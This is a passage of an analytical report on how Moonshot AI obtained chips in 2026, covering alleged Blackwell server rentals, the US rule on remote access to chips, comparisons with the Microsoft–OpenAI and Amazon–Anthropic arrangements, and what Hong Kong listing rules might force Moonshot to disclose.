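At 31 days on 20,000 chips, K3's main run would have taken about 15 million chip-hours, which would cost $34 million at $2.28 each. Even if Moonshot did the whole run on Alibaba's chips, that would be only about a sixth of what it reportedly paid Alibaba in those six months.

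## July to November 2026: reports that Moonshot also used other suppliers

Alibaba has less power over Moonshot if Moonshot can get chips elsewhere. Between July and November 2026, US officials and journalists described several other sources of chips, including servers in Thailand, a data centre in western China and cloud companies in Europe. Most of these reports concern Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after Hopper. Chinese companies cannot buy Blackwell chips without a US licence. Some of the reports have much stronger evidence than others.

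### The Blackwell allegations of July

Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, made the main accusation in a post on X, which Bloomberg reported on 22 July. He said that Moonshot had "acquired GB300-equipped servers" and had also used GB300s in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". The GB300 combines Blackwell chips with a general-purpose processor. According to *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026), a story on ChinaTechNews, Kratsios also accused Moonshot in the post of training K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Claude Fable.

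Moonshot and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Nvidia's boss disagreed with the accusation (Stan, 2026, *White House*), but his disagreement is weak evidence because Nvidia loses sales whenever Washington tightens the rules.

The accusation rests on Kratsios's word. As a White House official, he may have seen intelligence or customs records that nobody can publish, but the administration was also looking for reasons to tighten its controls. Kratsios stated as fact that Moonshot had the chips, but said only that it had "likely" trained models on them.

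Ferreira noted a week later that buying Blackwell systems would have broken Chinese import controls as well as American export controls. The government also alleges that Moonshot rented time on foreign clouds, which would not have involved importing anything.

The Information also reported that Nvidia chips outside China were decisive in developing K3, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026). Bloomberg reported that about 20,000 Hopper chips from Alibaba were a key portion of the computing behind the Kimi models. The two reports seem to conflict, but they could partly describe the same machines, because Alibaba has kept Nvidia chips in south-east Asia as well as in China. Adding up the chips from all the reports could therefore count some of them twice.

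In late July, Moonshot was planning Kimi K4, a model significantly larger than K3, and was seeking more access to Blackwell chips for it, according to *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4* (Chen, 2026). One Blackwell chip, the B200, is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 in 16-bit arithmetic, so it would shorten training. If K4 has twice as many active parameters as K3 and Moonshot trains it on twice as much text, the main run would take four times as many operations as K3's. At the utilisation assumed earlier for K3, that run would take about 124 days on 20,000 H100s or about 55 days on 20,000 B200s.

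### Europe and the servers in Qingyang

By early November, Moonshot was reportedly trying to rent Nvidia chips remotely from European neoclouds, which are smaller cloud companies that mostly rent out AI chips (Hess 2026, *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*). At the time, US law did not stop cloud companies from selling computing to Chinese customers. Moonshot reportedly wanted the chips mainly for inference, so it may have been trying to avoid another shortage like the one in July.

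On 10 November Bloomberg described financing documents that point to a supplier inside China. According to the documents, Moonshot signed a deal in August to rent 32 Super Micro servers with Nvidia B300 chips, a newer Blackwell model than the B200. The servers are in Qingyang, a city in western China and one of the country's national computing hubs. The rental is worth 432 million yuan, or $64.8 million.

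According to Stan's summary of the documents, the servers' owner is Lingmeixin, a Beijing company that describes itself on its website as a distributor of DJI drones. Lingmeixin borrowed 200 million yuan from Beijing Zhongguancun Bank to buy the servers, and offered them and its contract with Moonshot as security. The seller was a company that mainly sells alcoholic drinks and had recently moved into AI. The documents do not show where that company got the servers, and Bloomberg could not confirm whether anyone had obtained a US export licence.

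Moonshot disputes the documents. It said it has no business relationship with the company that owns the servers and neither took part in the financing nor approved it. Nvidia said the companies involved are not its customers and get no support from it. Super Micro said it does no business with them and follows all US export rules. Nvidia's and Super Micro's statements could both be true even if the documents are right about where the servers are, because the machines could have changed hands several times after leaving the manufacturer.

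The documents are better evidence than an unnamed source, since a bank relied on them to lend about $30 million, and a bank would normally check a contract accepted as security. But Lingmeixin had a motive to invent or exaggerate a contract with a famous customer, because the contract helped it get the loan. After Bloomberg asked for comment, Moonshot's name disappeared from the records. Somebody may have corrected a false entry or removed a true but awkward one. Moonshot was preparing to list its shares in Hong Kong, which gave it a strong reason to deny a deal for restricted chips whether or not it had made one.

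Even if Moonshot did rent the servers, they would replace very little of what Alibaba reportedly supplies. At eight chips each, 32 servers hold 256 chips. The B300 has about the same 16-bit speed as the B200, so the 256 chips equal about 580 H100s:

256 × 2.27 ≈ 580

That is less than 3% of the arithmetic speed of 20,000 H100s, H800s or H200s. K3's main training run would take about 31 days on 20,000 of those chips and nearly three years in Qingyang. Even if Alibaba's chips were all H20s, the slow version of Hopper, the Qingyang servers would have only about a fifth of their speed.

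The servers would be more useful for inference. Each B300 has 288 GB of memory, so two servers could hold K3's parameters at one byte per parameter, and all 32 could hold up to 16 copies. The servers would hold four copies if they were arranged in the groups of 64 chips that Moonshot recommends. They could also suit small experiments on software for Blackwell.

According to the documents, Moonshot would pay about $2 million to rent each server, which Bloomberg estimates is roughly 350% more than the going rate in the US. Taken literally, that is 4.5 times the US rate, which would be about $450,000 per server.

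Moonshot's reported bill at Alibaba allows a second comparison. If that bill paid for 20,000 Hopper chips, the price was about $2.28 per chip-hour, and $64.8 million would buy 28 million chip-hours. The Qingyang servers would have to run day and night for more than five years to do as much arithmetic. A customer would hardly accept such terms if Alibaba were offering more chips at its usual price. If the documents are accurate, then, Moonshot probably could not get all the computing it wanted from Alibaba in August, a few weeks after it had stopped selling subscriptions for lack of capacity. (It may also have wanted Blackwell chips in particular, which Alibaba is not known to have offered.)

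### Buying a chip, renting one abroad and renting one in China

US export rules mostly regulate the movement of chips, so the legal questions a B300 raises can depend on who owns it and where it is. The rule that took effect on 19 November changed the legal position for chips abroad.

| What the Chinese company does | US rules before 19 November 2026 | US rules since then |
|---|---|---|
| Buys a Blackwell chip, in China or elsewhere | The seller needs a licence | The seller needs a licence |
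| Rents Blackwell chips in a third country | No general licence requirement for renting | The data centre's chips need a licence if it supplies "significant" computing to companies with Chinese headquarters or parents |
| Rents Blackwell chips already in China | Whoever exported the chips to China needed a licence | The same |

A seller needs a US licence to send an advanced chip to China, or to a company in another country if that company's headquarters or ultimate parent is in China. A memo in May 2026 reaffirmed the ban on selling Blackwell chips to Chinese companies. If Moonshot acquired GB300 servers without a licence, as Kratsios alleged, the licence requirement would have applied whether the servers were in China or Thailand. To bring them into mainland China, the buyer would also have to satisfy Chinese import rules.

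When a Chinese company rents a chip abroad, it buys a service and the chip stays with its owner, so Hess could describe Moonshot's search in Europe as using a loophole rather than breaking the law. This also makes the second half of Kratsios's accusation harder to assess, because using GB300s in Thailand was not obviously illegal in July if their owner had obtained them lawfully. Washington may disagree. Morrison Foerster warns that the new rule makes "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data centres that served Chinese companies remotely.

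Whether a chip already in China is legal to use depends mainly on how it got there. If the exporter had no licence, the export was illegal, and renting the chip out later does not change that. US regulations also forbid anyone from using, financing or servicing an item they know was exported illegally. A company that rented the chip without knowing might not have broken this rule. US authorities have little direct power over a supplier and customer who are both in China, but they can put companies on the Entity List, which restricts what American suppliers may sell them. Being listed would be serious for a company about to sell shares to international investors.

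### How the November rule works

Washington had considered controlling chips abroad before. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. The Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce the rule, and it took a year and a half to produce a replacement. Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally withdraws the old rule and puts three main restrictions on chips in foreign data centres:

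- A company needs a licence to ship advanced chips to a data centre if it knows that the centre will give Chinese companies access to significant computing power, whether directly or through somebody else. The owner or operator also needs a licence if the centre begins doing so later.
- A data centre that already served such customers has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if it wants to continue. Otherwise it may "face future export restrictions".
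- Advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil need a licence because of the risk that they will be diverted. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the US are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments.

The threshold for significant computing is 12 million points on the scale that US regulators use to score chips. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s (KIberblick gives 750) or about 330 B200s. Linked data centres count as one. On that many chips, K3's main training run would take more than two years, so a developer of models this large needs a supplier with a licence.

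The exporter or the data centre must apply, not the Chinese customer, so Moonshot needs a supplier that is willing to do so. Officials will consider applications case by case. Many suppliers will probably prefer other customers while chips are in demand.

Commercial recommender systems, the programs that choose which products or posts to show a user, are exempt from the limit on remote access. The exemption helps companies with shopping or social media businesses, such as Alibaba, but does not cover Moonshot's language models.

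The rule could still hurt Alibaba as a supplier. If its 20,000 Hopper chips are abroad and are H100s, H800s or H200s, they amount to about 26 times the threshold, and Moonshot would risk losing both those chips and the alternatives to them. If the chips are in mainland China, the rule on foreign data centres would not affect Alibaba's supply and would remove some of its competitors.

The rule affected Moonshot quickly. In the week that Washington announced it, Moonshot dropped a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. The deal was far larger than the one in the Qingyang documents. At an assumed $4.50 per chip-hour (an American H100 rent of $2.00, scaled up for Blackwell's speed), $150 million would rent about 3,800 Blackwell chips for a year, equivalent to about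 8,600 H100s.

Moonshot could have waited to see whether the data centre obtained a licence, or whether the rule changed after the public comment period, which lasts until 19 January 2027. China's Commerce Ministry had already warned on 17 November that it would take countermeasures if the US acted unilaterally, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). Moonshot apparently did not expect a licence, a rule change or the threat of countermeasures to rescue the deal soon.

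### Huawei and other Chinese chips

A tenant in China can avoid the American licensing problem by using Chinese chips. Huawei's Ascend processors are the best-known alternative to Nvidia's. Huawei and Alibaba Cloud both had software for running K3 ready on the day Moonshot released the model's parameters in late July, according to DIGITIMES's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 secures Day 0 support from Alibaba Cloud* (2026). That usually requires early access to a new model's design, so Moonshot probably worked with both companies beforehand.

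Such support is not evidence that Moonshot trained K3 on Ascend chips. To run a finished model, a chip only has to calculate the next token from fixed parameters. Training also requires software that works out how to adjust every parameter, and thousands of chips that stay synchronized for weeks. A fault that would delay one user's answer during inference can stop a whole training run. K3 uses an unusual form of attention, so Moonshot would also have to write and test fast training code for it on each new type of chip.

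Huawei has trained its own Pangu models on Ascend chips, so Moonshot could move some of its work there over time, perhaps starting with the part of reinforcement learning in which the model generates text. But there is no public evidence that Moonshot had trained a flagship model on Chinese chips by the end of November, and its repeated efforts to get Blackwell chips suggest that it did not see the Chinese ones as a full substitute.

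Moonshot could use Chinese chips and still rely on Alibaba, which rents out T-Head's processors through its cloud. Huawei is a more independent supplier because it is not among Moonshot's known investors, although, like Alibaba, it develops its own language models.

### What the alternatives are worth in a negotiation

Moonshot can bargain much better over inference than over training because it can serve users from many separate groups of chips, including Huawei's. China Money Network reports that Microsoft, Amazon and Google will host Kimi if their revenue-sharing talks with Moonshot succeed. They would then supply the chips for their own customers. Moonshot would not need Alibaba's machines to serve those customers, but it would give up part of the revenue.

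Moonshot needs thousands of fast chips on one network for training, and few suppliers can offer those. Tencent, which is also a Moonshot shareholder, is the most plausible one in China. If Tencent was among the internet companies that had about 10,000 H200s each by November, and it rented them all to Moonshot, K3's main training run would take about two months on them. But Tencent also trains its own language models, so Moonshot would be asking another competitor for scarce chips.

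The price of Moonshot's next-best supplier limits what Alibaba can charge. When Moonshot could rent abroad, that limit was probably not far above US rents, which were about $2.00 an hour for an H100 in August. If the only alternative were a Chinese supplier charging 4.5 times the US price, as in the Qingyang documents, the limit would be about $9 an hour. Even a much smaller increase would matter, because on 20,000 chips every extra dollar per chip-hour costs Moonshot $175 million a year. Alibaba's stake in Moonshot gives it a reason not to overcharge, but it owns perhaps a fifth to a quarter of the company, so it would bear only a minority of any damage.

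Insiders forecast that the gap between Moonshot's flagship models could grow from six months to twelve or more if the company loses all access to overseas computing, according to KIberblick, which relays reports by Reuters and The Information. K4 would then arrive in mid-2027. If computing were the only constraint, a doubled gap would mean that about half the computing for a new model had come from abroad. This estimate is crude, because a larger model takes longer anyway and people in the industry have an interest in making the rule look damaging.

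It still suggests that Moonshot had a real alternative to its suppliers in China until November and has since lost much of it. Z.ai faces the same problem. The new restrictions could delay its GLM-5.5 model, planned for November, until the first quarter of 2027 or later. Both companies now have reason to look for more chips inside China, where Alibaba is one of the few companies that can rent them out in large numbers.

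## August to December 2026: the arrangement set beside Microsoft–OpenAI and Amazon–Anthropic

Moonshot lost foreign suppliers in the autumn of 2026, while OpenAI and Anthropic were free to add new ones. Both American developers now rent computing from several companies, and Microsoft has given up most of its say over where OpenAI buys it. The Microsoft–OpenAI and Amazon–Anthropic deals have therefore changed a good deal since January 2025, which affects how they compare with Alibaba's.

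### OpenAI's looser ties to Microsoft

On 28 October 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors have to weigh a stated public purpose against profit. The non-profit foundation still controls it (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI completes for-profit restructuring and grants Microsoft a 27% stake*). Microsoft was left with a stake of roughly 27%, which the two companies valued at about $135 billion in a joint announcement (OpenAI, 2025). Without OpenAI's recent funding rounds the stake would have been 32.5%, so Microsoft has been diluted in the same way as Alibaba.

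In the new contract, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's computing, and OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products now runs through 2032 and covers artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the old licence excluded. An independent panel must confirm any claim by OpenAI to have reached AGI. Microsoft keeps its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel confirms such a claim or until 2030, whichever comes first. Microsoft may also pursue AGI alone or with other partners, and OpenAI may now release open-weight models.

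OpenAI used its new freedom within a week, signing a seven-year, $38 billion contract with Amazon's cloud division, AWS, on 3 November. It already had a contract with Oracle, reportedly worth $300 billion. In February 2026 Amazon announced that it would invest $50 billion in OpenAI, and in April Microsoft agreed to let OpenAI offer its models and products on other companies' platforms, according to Lu's *OpenAI撑起微软七成AI收入，合作背后竞争升温* (2026), an article from the Chinese news group Yicai. Malik's *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset* (2026) reported such a change in late July, which may be the April deal or a further amendment.

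Microsoft has become a more direct competitor to OpenAI. In June 2026 it released seven models of its own, the MAI family. Sweezy (2026), in *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models*, links them to the freedom Microsoft gained from the new terms.

OpenAI's payments to Microsoft also exceed Microsoft's investment. Microsoft earned $24.1 billion from OpenAI in the year to June 2026, including its share of OpenAI's revenue, according to a company filing that Lu cites. By then it had paid in $11.9 billion of the $13 billion it had promised since 2019. Excluding the $6 billion that OpenAI still owed Microsoft in June leaves $18.1 billion. Even if OpenAI had saved all of Microsoft's $11.9 billion for that one year, at least $6.2 billion of its payments would have come from customers or other investors. The conflicting figures from Musk's trial did not support so firm a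 conclusion. Bishop (2026), in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*, reports that OpenAI brought in another $10 billion in the following quarter, about 11% of Microsoft's total revenue.

### Anthropic's listing and its cloud contracts

Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time in November 2026. Its filings for the sale describe its dealings with Amazon in far more detail than anyone has published about Moonshot and Alibaba. Anthropic (2026) announced a price of $83 a share on 18 November and reported a total of 1.127 billion shares when the sale closed two days later. The shares sold for $93.5 billion, of which about $91.6 billion went to Anthropic before fees and the rest to existing shareholders.

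Anthropic had added cloud partners over the preceding year. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* dates the main deals. In November 2025 Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion and Nvidia up to $10 billion, and Anthropic committed to spend $30 billion on Azure. In April 2026 Anthropic reached an agreement with Google and Broadcom over TPUs, Google's own AI chips. Later that month Amazon invested $5 billion and promised up to $20 billion more, depending on milestones, and Anthropic promised to spend at least $100 billion at AWS over ten years. Google has pledged up to $40 billion, according to the financial site Parameter.

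An amended filing of 2 November shows that Anthropic must spend at least $121.3 billion with Google, $110.0 billion with Amazon and $44.9 billion with Microsoft (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*). Anthropic owes the money whether or not it uses the capacity, but it pays only as the cloud companies deliver it.

Amazon had invested $18 billion in Anthropic by then, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026). Anthropic has therefore promised Amazon about six dollars of cloud spending for each dollar invested, up from one dollar in the 2023 deal. Most of that spending has to come from customers and other investors.

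Amazon and Google own large stakes in Anthropic but have almost no votes in it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026) takes its ownership figures from a version of the filing that assumed a smaller sale at a lower price, so the final stakes are probably slightly lower. Both companies hold a class of shares that normally carries no votes. Founder LLC, a company through which Anthropic's founders act, holds 50.1% of the voting power on most matters.

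One of Anthropic's financing agreements resembles Alibaba's use of cloud credits. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, explains that Anthropic leases AI hardware from Broadcom, which will accept notes, a form of IOU, for up to $42 billion of the rent. Anthropic can never draw the notes as cash. They normally carry 9% interest, which Broadcom adds to the debt every quarter, so $1 billion of rent deferred for five years would grow to about $1.56 billion. Moonshot likewise could spend its 2024 credits only on computing, but it paid for them with shares, while Anthropic takes on debt.

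Amazon also ties funding to computing capacity. It has given Anthropic a credit facility that becomes available in stages as Amazon delivers that capacity, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up* by Cape Fear Advisors. This protects Anthropic from borrowing for machines that do not exist yet, but Anthropic cannot use the loan to get machines elsewhere if Amazon is late.

Anthropic states in the filing that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors". Sales through their marketplaces brought in 44% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. According to *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* (Rijo, 2026), Anthropic's models run on Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs, and Nvidia and AMD chips, which it manages as one pool. Amazon alone supplies more than a million Trainium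 chips, according to the investor site Webull. That is over fifty times the number of chips Bloomberg reported for Moonshot, although the two kinds differ in speed.

### The three relationships term by term

The table gives the main terms as they stood in early December 2026. In the last column, "filed" means a company disclosed the fact in a securities filing, "reported" means it comes from journalists or their sources, and "unknown" means it can't be determined from public information.

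| Term | Microsoft–OpenAI | Amazon–Anthropic | Alibaba–Moonshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of stake | About 27% in October 2025 | About 14.7%, projected just before the listing | Filed: about 36% in March 2024. Unknown: the stake today (a fifth to a quarter in July 2026, by calculation) |
| Cash or credits | $11.9 billion, much of it as Azure credits | $18 billion, at first as convertible notes; further money depends on milestones | Reported: just under half of the first $0.8 billion in credits, and part of some later investments |
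| Chips supplied | Mostly Nvidia | More than a million of Amazon's own Trainium chips | Reported: about 20,000 Nvidia Hoppers. Unknown: which type |
| Exclusivity | Largely gone since April 2026 | None | Reported: Alibaba expects companies it backs to use its cloud. Unknown: whether any contract requires it |
| Technology rights | Licence to models and products through 2032 | Sells Claude on its cloud; no wider licence known | Unknown, apart from what K3's public licence allows |
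| Board rights | No director; the foundation controls OpenAI | Shares normally carry no votes | Reported: Alibaba stays out of management. Unknown: board seats and vetoes |
| Rival model | Yes, MAI | Yes | Filed: yes, Qwen |
| Ease of leaving | May rent elsewhere, but agreed to buy $250 billion more from Azure | May rent elsewhere, but owes at least $110.0 billion by 2036 | Reported: Moonshot has looked for chips elsewhere. Unknown: length of contract, notice period and penalties |

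In its filings, Alibaba has disclosed its 2024 stake in Moonshot and the existence of Qwen, its own model family, but almost nothing else about the deal. The rest of the Alibaba–Moonshot column relies on unnamed sources, and the rows on control are missing the most information.

### How far the comparison with Microsoft holds

In early 2024, Alibaba's arrangement with Moonshot was fairly similar to Microsoft's with OpenAI. Each cloud company bought a large minority stake in a developer that had little revenue, and paid partly in computing, which brought the developer into the investor's data centres. Both cloud companies now sell models that compete with the developer's.

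The arrangements are much less alike in the rights they give the investor. Microsoft obtained exclusive hosting, an exclusive licence and a veto over major decisions, and OpenAI spent years negotiating its way out of the exclusive terms. No source describes similar rights for Alibaba, though its preferred shares may well carry some vetoes. Microsoft can also see OpenAI's confidential research methods. Alibaba can study K3's public parameters, as anyone can, but nothing published suggests that Moonshot shares its confidential methods with the team that builds Qwen.

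Microsoft also depends on OpenAI far more than Alibaba depends on Moonshot. Lu estimates that OpenAI accounted for about 70% of Microsoft's AI revenue in the year to June 2026, whereas Moonshot's reported cloud bill was about 6% of Alibaba's AI revenue in the first half of that year. Both figures are rough, because Lu had to work out Microsoft's total from a growth rate and Moonshot's bill comes from a single unnamed source, but even large errors in either would not close the gap. Microsoft would lose most of the revenue from its fastest-growing business if OpenAI left, while Alibaba could rent the scarce chips freed by Moonshot's departure to another customer or use them for Qwen.

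Microsoft has come to resemble Alibaba in backing several AI developers. Alibaba had backed five Chinese developers by 2024. Microsoft began with OpenAI alone and has since invested in Anthropic and in Mistral, a French developer. Amazon has now invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic.

Gains on these shares also greatly affect the investors' reported profits. Amazon had net income of $62.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, and its results included $53.4 billion of pre-tax gains, mainly from Anthropic. Alibaba's profit in the March quarter depended on such gains too.

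Overall, Alibaba's arrangement with Moonshot is closer to Amazon–Anthropic than to Microsoft–OpenAI. Alibaba and Amazon are each one of several investors, have no known control over the developer and sell its models alongside their own. The main difference is that Anthropic's software for Trainium chips ties Anthropic to Amazon's data centres, whereas Moonshot's software for Nvidia chips would run just as well at another cloud company that had enough of them.

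### Whether money can replace the chips

Few other cloud companies in China have enough chips. On a second view of the relationship, this shortage sets it apart from both American deals, because Moonshot could not easily replace Alibaba's chips even if it had the cash.

The American developers have had little trouble finding suppliers. OpenAI signed with Amazon six days after Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts Anthropic's cash at $131 billion before the listing and its commitments to buy computing at roughly $800 billion. Those commitments are alarming for investors, but they also show that many companies are willing to promise Anthropic capacity.

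Moonshot also has plenty of money relative to its needs. At the price implied by its reported Alibaba bill, 20,000 Hopper chips cost about $400 million a year, so the $3.5 billion that Moonshot raised in July would rent them for nearly nine years. Yet it had to turn away new subscribers that month and gave up the Indonesian deal in November. If the Qingyang documents are right, it was also willing to pay far more than the American price.

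There are good objections to this view. Chips are scarce in the United States as well, and Anthropic has to commit up to ten years ahead to get them. FTC staff found that some American start-ups could not get short-term chip rentals in 2023, although they presumably had the money. Sacra estimates that Moonshot's annualised revenue more than tripled between June and August 2026, so it must have found more capacity or used what it had much better. The July shortage may also have been due more to bad forecasting than to export controls.

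But the two shortages have different causes. An American developer waits for factories and power supplies, and can move up the queue by outbidding other customers. Moonshot needs somebody to obtain permits from Washington, Beijing or both, which a higher offer does not speed up. Because the obstacle is permits, Moonshot's shortage could also end quickly. If Beijing let in the H200s reportedly stored in Hong Kong, several companies could rent Moonshot a large cluster within months.

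The second view is therefore right about training but much less so about inference. It also fits the situation since the US rule of 19 November better than the situation in July.

Contract terms also matter more when chips are scarce. One of Anthropic's deals, for up to $45 billion of computing on Nvidia chips, lets either side leave with 90 days' notice, according to the investor site inter.capital. Anthropic could then turn to several other suppliers. If Moonshot's agreement with Alibaba had the same clause and Alibaba used it, Moonshot would have three months to replace 20,000 chips, possibly while training K4.

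### Moonshot prepares to list in Hong Kong

Some of the unknowns in the table may soon become public, because Moonshot is preparing to sell shares in Hong Kong. In July it sent its investors a resolution to approve the listing, according to *China’s Moonshot plans IPO in 6 months after AI breakthrough* (2026). On 2 September the Chinese outlet LatePost reported that Moonshot had filed confidentially for the listing, according to Osawa's *Moonshot AI Files Confidentially for Hong Kong IPO*.

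Moonshot has not confirmed the reported Hong Kong IPO filing. It declined to comment on the September report and had called a similar rumour in August untrue, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI reportedly submits confidential Hong Kong IPO filing* (2026). China Money Network reports that Moonshot aims to raise $3 billion.

In late July Moonshot was hoping to list as soon as 2026, but by October its target was the first quarter of 2027, according to Kitson (2026), in *Moonshot AI reaches valuation of $50 billion and targets IPO*. It is also considering a second listing in Shanghai, which Ruberry (2026), in *Chinese AI startup Moonshot reportedly eyes Hong Kong, Shanghai dual-listing*, attributes to its need for cash and the long queue of companies waiting to list in Hong Kong. Moonshot appears not to have published a prospectus by early December. When a company applies confidentially, the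 first public version normally appears after the exchange's hearing, often only weeks before trading starts.

Moonshot had to change its legal structure before it could apply. Chinese start-ups with foreign investors often set up a holding company abroad, which owns or controls the business in China and issues shares to the investors. Bankers call a company that lists in Hong Kong this way a red chip. In July Moonshot was still reworking such a structure, according to China Money Network's *China’s Moonshot AI Prepares for IPO in Hong Kong* (2026). By September, after new moves by Chinese regulators, it had unwound the overseas holding company and made a mainland Chinese company the parent.

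This matters for Alibaba because investors in a red chip normally hold their shares in the overseas company. When that company goes, they have to exchange these for shares in the mainland one, and everybody has to agree on the terms. Hong Kong's exchange also generally requires early investors to give up special rights, such as vetoes, once a company lists. Any vetoes that Alibaba has at Moonshot will therefore probably end in 2027, while its power as a supplier will not. (The new structure makes no difference under the American rule on foreign data centres, which already covered Moonshot because its headquarters are in Beijing.)

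The reported $50 billion valuation is less exact than it sounds. TechNode's *Moonshot AI reportedly opens pre-IPO round at $50 billion valuation* (2026) describes a funding round that had just opened in early August. *China’s Moonshot AI passes funding goal to hit $45.2 billion valuation* (2026) specifies that the $50 billion excluded any new money, so the company would be worth more after the round. The round was still under way in September, and Kitson wrote about it in October as if it had closed. Nobody has reported how much it raised.

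A $50 billion valuation would be about 50 times Moonshot's annualised revenue in August. The July round valued the company lower, but at more than 100 times its annualised revenue in June. Investors valued DeepSeek at about $74 billion and Z.ai at $66 billion in September, according to China Money Network.

In early September, China Money Network described Moonshot's talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google about hosting Kimi. No outcome appears to have become public. All three companies own shares in Anthropic, and according to Kratsios, Moonshot used outputs from Anthropic's models to train K3.

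If the talks succeed, customers will be able to buy both Kimi and Claude on all three of these clouds. Anthropic makes its own contracts with customers and pays the cloud company a fee. With Kimi, the cloud company could run the downloaded parameters itself, charge the customer and pass on a share to Moonshot. At 30%, the most that Moonshot reportedly asked for, Moonshot would receive $300 million from $1 billion of sales without having to find any chips. Alibaba would gain as a shareholder but, as a supplier, would miss the chance to rent out the computing power.

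### What Hong Kong's rules could make public

Hong Kong's listing rules cover deals between a listed company and its insiders, called connected transactions, because an insider could use its influence to get better terms than an outsider would. Anyone who controls 10% or more of the votes at a shareholders' meeting counts as an insider, and so do that shareholder's subsidiaries. If Alibaba has at least 10% of Moonshot's votes after the listing, Moonshot's purchases from Alibaba Cloud will fall under these rules.

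Alibaba will almost certainly be above that level unless it sells shares. If the private round raises $3 billion at a $50 billion valuation, the public sale then raises another $3 billion at $53 billion, and Alibaba buys nothing in either, a stake of between 20% and 25% would fall to between 18% and 22%. The test counts votes, so this would be less certain if Moonshot's founders had shares with extra votes.

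For an agreement that continues over several years, such as renting computers, the rules work roughly as follows:

1. The company signs a written agreement, normally for no more than three years, on ordinary commercial terms or better.
2. It sets an annual cap, the most it may spend under the agreement in each year, and explains how it arrived at the number.
3. It compares the cap with its own revenue, assets and market value. If all of these ratios are below 0.1%, the deal is exempt. If they are all below 5%, the company has to disclose the deal but does not need a vote.
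4. If any ratio reaches 5%, independent shareholders have to approve the deal after hearing from an independent financial adviser. The insider cannot vote.
5. Every year, the independent directors and the auditors check that the company has kept to the terms and the cap.

(There are further exemptions for very small sums.)

Moonshot would be far above the 5% line. Its reported spending at Alibaba Cloud is about $400 million a year, which is only 0.8% of a $50 billion market value but 40% of the $1 billion in annualised revenue that Sacra estimated for August. The rules use revenue for the last full year, which would make the ratio even higher.

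A vote would probably be years away, though. The exchange usually waives the vote for agreements signed before listing, since buyers of the new shares can read about them in the prospectus. Moonshot would need a vote when it renewed the agreement, or earlier if it wanted to spend more than the cap. Tencent and China Mobile, which are shareholders and run rival clouds, could then probably vote on Alibaba's contract while Alibaba could not.

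The cap could also delay Moonshot's purchases. If demand exceeded its forecasts by as much as it did in July 2026, Moonshot might have to call a shareholders' meeting, which takes weeks, before buying more computing from Alibaba. It could buy from an unconnected supplier immediately. Moonshot therefore has a reason to set the cap well above its expected spending, which would make the figure less useful to outsiders.

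MiniMax is the nearest precedent. It listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 with Alibaba among its shareholders, and its prospectus covers its purchases from Alibaba Cloud. If Moonshot has to treat Alibaba as a connected supplier, its own prospectus should set out what it spent with Alibaba in recent years, how the two companies agree on prices, how long the contract runs and what the caps are.

The past spending would be the most useful of these. Around $400 million for 2026 would support the reported cloud bill and fit a cluster of 20,000 Hopper chips. A figure of $40 million would be too low for 20,000 H100s or H200s at close to normal prices, unless credits covered the rest. The figure would also help readers interpret Alibaba's accounts, which combine cloud sales to all the companies it partly owns into one sum of 9.4 billion yuan. Moonshot would also have to publish its research spending,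 which would allow an estimate like those Epoch AI has made for MiniMax and Z.ai.

Moonshot's prospectus may still leave out what Alibaba and Bloomberg's sources disagreed about in July. The rules on connected transactions deal with money, so Moonshot could comply without naming a chip or the location of a data centre. Even in a very detailed filing, Anthropic blacked out chip prices and the revenue targets attached to Google's money. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' filings and found eighteen relationships, only four of which both sides named. Amazon's and Anthropic's valuations of the same notes differed by $15.7 billion.

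Companies that list in Hong Kong often refer to their main suppliers by labels such as "Supplier A", but they must name any connected supplier. Moonshot's prospectus could therefore contain more about Alibaba than about any other supplier, including any that rent Blackwell chips to the company.

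## Who controls AI computing power in China at the end of 2026

Moonshot's prospectus may show how much computing it buys from Alibaba, but not how easily it could buy the same computing elsewhere. That depends on who makes China's AI chips, who rents them out in large clusters, and which developers have no other supplier. Alibaba made 7% of the AI chips shipped to Chinese data centres in the first half of 2026, while Nvidia and Huawei together made 62%. But Alibaba took about 42% of the revenue from AI cloud services, and it owns shares in at least two of the developers that rent from it.

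### Who makes the chips

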